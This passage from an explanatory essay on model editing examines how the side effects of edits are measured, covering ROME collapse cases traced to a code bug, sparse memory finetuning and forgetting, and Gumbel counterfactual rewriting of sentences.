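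Divergence is still useful to an engineer who has found that it predicts results on their chosen benchmarks, because they can monitor it during training without running the benchmarks each time. But the engineer has only shown that it predicts those benchmarks.

### Small edits that ruined whole models

The measures of weight change also disagree with each other. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make each edit in CounterFact on a fresh copy of the original model. Each edit was a rank-one change to a single matrix. Of nearly 22,000 edits, 77 ruined GPT-2 XL, 85 ruined GPT-J and 21 ruined Llama2-7b. The worst-affected models did little better than guessing on standard tests, and one produced nonsense when the researchers asked it to write.

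They found these cases by computing each model's perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. Two edits to GPT-2 XL show how badly a short list of facts can mislead:

| | Original model | Maker of the product Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | Home of Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | | 1 | 0 |
| Perplexity | 68.39 | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| Accuracy on a test of physical common sense (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

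The ruined model had a perfect locality score, while the healthy one had the worst possible score. Rank couldn't distinguish the edits either. The size of the weight change might have been a warning sign, at least in Llama2-7b, where a ruined model's weights had moved much further than a healthy one's.

Later work traced the collapse to an error in ROME's code. ROME divides its update by kᵀC⁻¹k, where k is the key for the subject of the edit. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that the code used two different keys in this product, one averaged over prompts with various words before the subject and the other taken from the subject alone. The two keys were usually similar, but in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J they differed greatly when the subject was a single word at the start of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, the product averaged 9.60 in size for normal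 edits but 0.04 for those that caused collapse, and dividing by such a small number produced an enormous update. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently examined these sudden collapses and released a new version of the code.

Using the averaged key throughout reduced the highest perplexity among GPT-2 XL's problem cases from about 26,085 to 71. But only 5 percent of these edits succeeded, because the test prompts still began with the subject. When the researchers put random text in front of the prompts, all the edits succeeded.

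The collapse is poor evidence against ROME's measure of change, because the faulty program didn't find the smallest change by that measure. It is better evidence against judging an edit by its rank or by tests on a few unrelated facts, since neither showed that the model had stopped working.

### Updates that touch few weights

An editor might hope to limit side effects by changing as few weights as possible. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that includes a memory of one million slots and consults only a few of them for each token. At each training step, they updated only the 500 slots that the new text used most heavily relative to a sample of general web text.

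After a model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence with the memory method, its score on other questions fell by 11 percent. For a similar amount of learning, the score fell by 89 percent when all the weights of a standard model were trained, and by 71 percent with LoRA, which limits the rank of the update. The memory method used a different optimizer in the main comparison, but it also caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same one.

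The result depends on which slots are updated, not just how many. Lin and colleagues also tried updating the same number of slots, chosen only by how heavily the new text used them. The model then forgot more, because some of those slots also served general purposes such as grammar. The difference grew when they updated only 50 slots.

Using the trivia questions themselves as the background text, instead of web text, significantly increased forgetting. Like the sample that ROME uses to compute C, the background text determines which parts of the model the edit protects. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) compares this way of choosing slots with one based on KL divergence and finds that the balance between learning and retention depends on the task.

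A more basic weakness of counting changed weights is that the count can depend on how the computer stores them. Shenfeld and colleagues found this when they checked an earlier claim that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. They saw the same pattern, but it came from training in bfloat16, a number format with so few digits that many small changes were rounded away. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer confined to a small part of the network.

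### Rewriting a sentence with the same random draws

Fact counts and divergence both summarize a model's behaviour over many prompts. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead asked how an intervention would have changed a particular sentence. Running the edited model doesn't answer this, because models sample tokens at random, so even the original model would usually write something different the second time.

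Ravfogel and colleagues solve the problem by reusing the random draws. A program can choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. Given a sentence from the original model, they sample random numbers that could have produced it and run the edited model with the same numbers. If the edit has no effect, the edited model produces the same sentence.

One study used MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL so that it placed the Louvre in Rome, and separately so that it placed the koala's habitat in New Zealand. The original model continued 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, which were unlikely to concern either subject. The edits still changed these continuations, by a typical edit distance of 10 to 15 percent of their length. That was the smallest effect of any intervention in the study, including methods that steer a model's internal states towards honesty. A single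 changed token can alter everything after it, so slight differences in probability add up over a sentence.

The edit was both too weak and too broad on 75 sentences about the Louvre. The museum was still in Paris in 45.4 percent of the rewritten sentences. When the edit did move it to Rome, other details often changed too. One rewritten sentence also changed the museum's founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108.

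Ravfogel and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the edit was not minimal. They are clearly right about the unrelated Wikipedia sentences, but the Louvre's founder is a less clear case. A museum in Rome is more likely than one in Paris to have been founded by a pope, so a careful reader might have revised that belief too. In a word-by-word comparison of the two sentences, the new founder counts as damage, just as Ben's move does in CounterFact.

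The comparison also depends on how the program uses its random numbers. Suppose an edit changes the probabilities of "Paris", "Rome" and "Lyon" from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Three programs can all draw tokens with exactly these probabilities:

| How the program draws a token | How often the edit changes the token |
|---|---|
| a separate random number for each token, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' method | 23% |
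| one random number, with intervals in the order Paris, Rome, Lyon | 20% |
| one random number, with intervals in the order Paris, Lyon, Rome | 40% |

Reordering the intervals is enough to double the measured effect. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that a model's probabilities don't determine how a sentence would have turned out. They defend their choice as simple and long used in research on human decisions.

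### Whether sensible choices agree

Perhaps every reasonable list of facts and every reasonable measure favours the same edit, in which case the editor's choice among them would not matter.

The evidence supports this for large differences. Reinforcement learning disturbed models less than supervised fine-tuning by almost every test researchers tried. Shenfeld and colleagues found this with divergence, benchmarks, and a comparison of internal states on Wikipedia paragraphs, where similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The collapsed models failed on both perplexity and ordinary benchmarks. Some choices of background text are also interchangeable. Lin and colleagues got much the same result when they replaced the web text with questions from one of the tests whose scores they wanted to protect.

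The measures are more likely to disagree about smaller differences. In four of Chen and colleagues' six comparisons, which kind of supervised fine-tuning changed the model less depended on the measure. Among editing methods, Liu and colleagues found almost no agreement between locality rankings based on recorded answers, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues reversed a ranking by adding one sentence to the prompts. Someone choosing between two good editing methods will usually face differences of this size.

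Researchers can also agree more easily about abilities than about facts. Hardly anyone would want a model to become worse at programming because it had learned some chemistry, so researchers can agree that this is a loss even if they disagree about how to measure it. They have no such agreement about whether Ben should still be in Paris after the edit that moves Ana. An edit that leaves him there would probably score better both on a count of unchanged neighbouring facts and on divergence on the same prompts. But both measures compare the edited model's answer with its old one, so the better scores are not evidence that Ben stayed in Paris when Ana moved.
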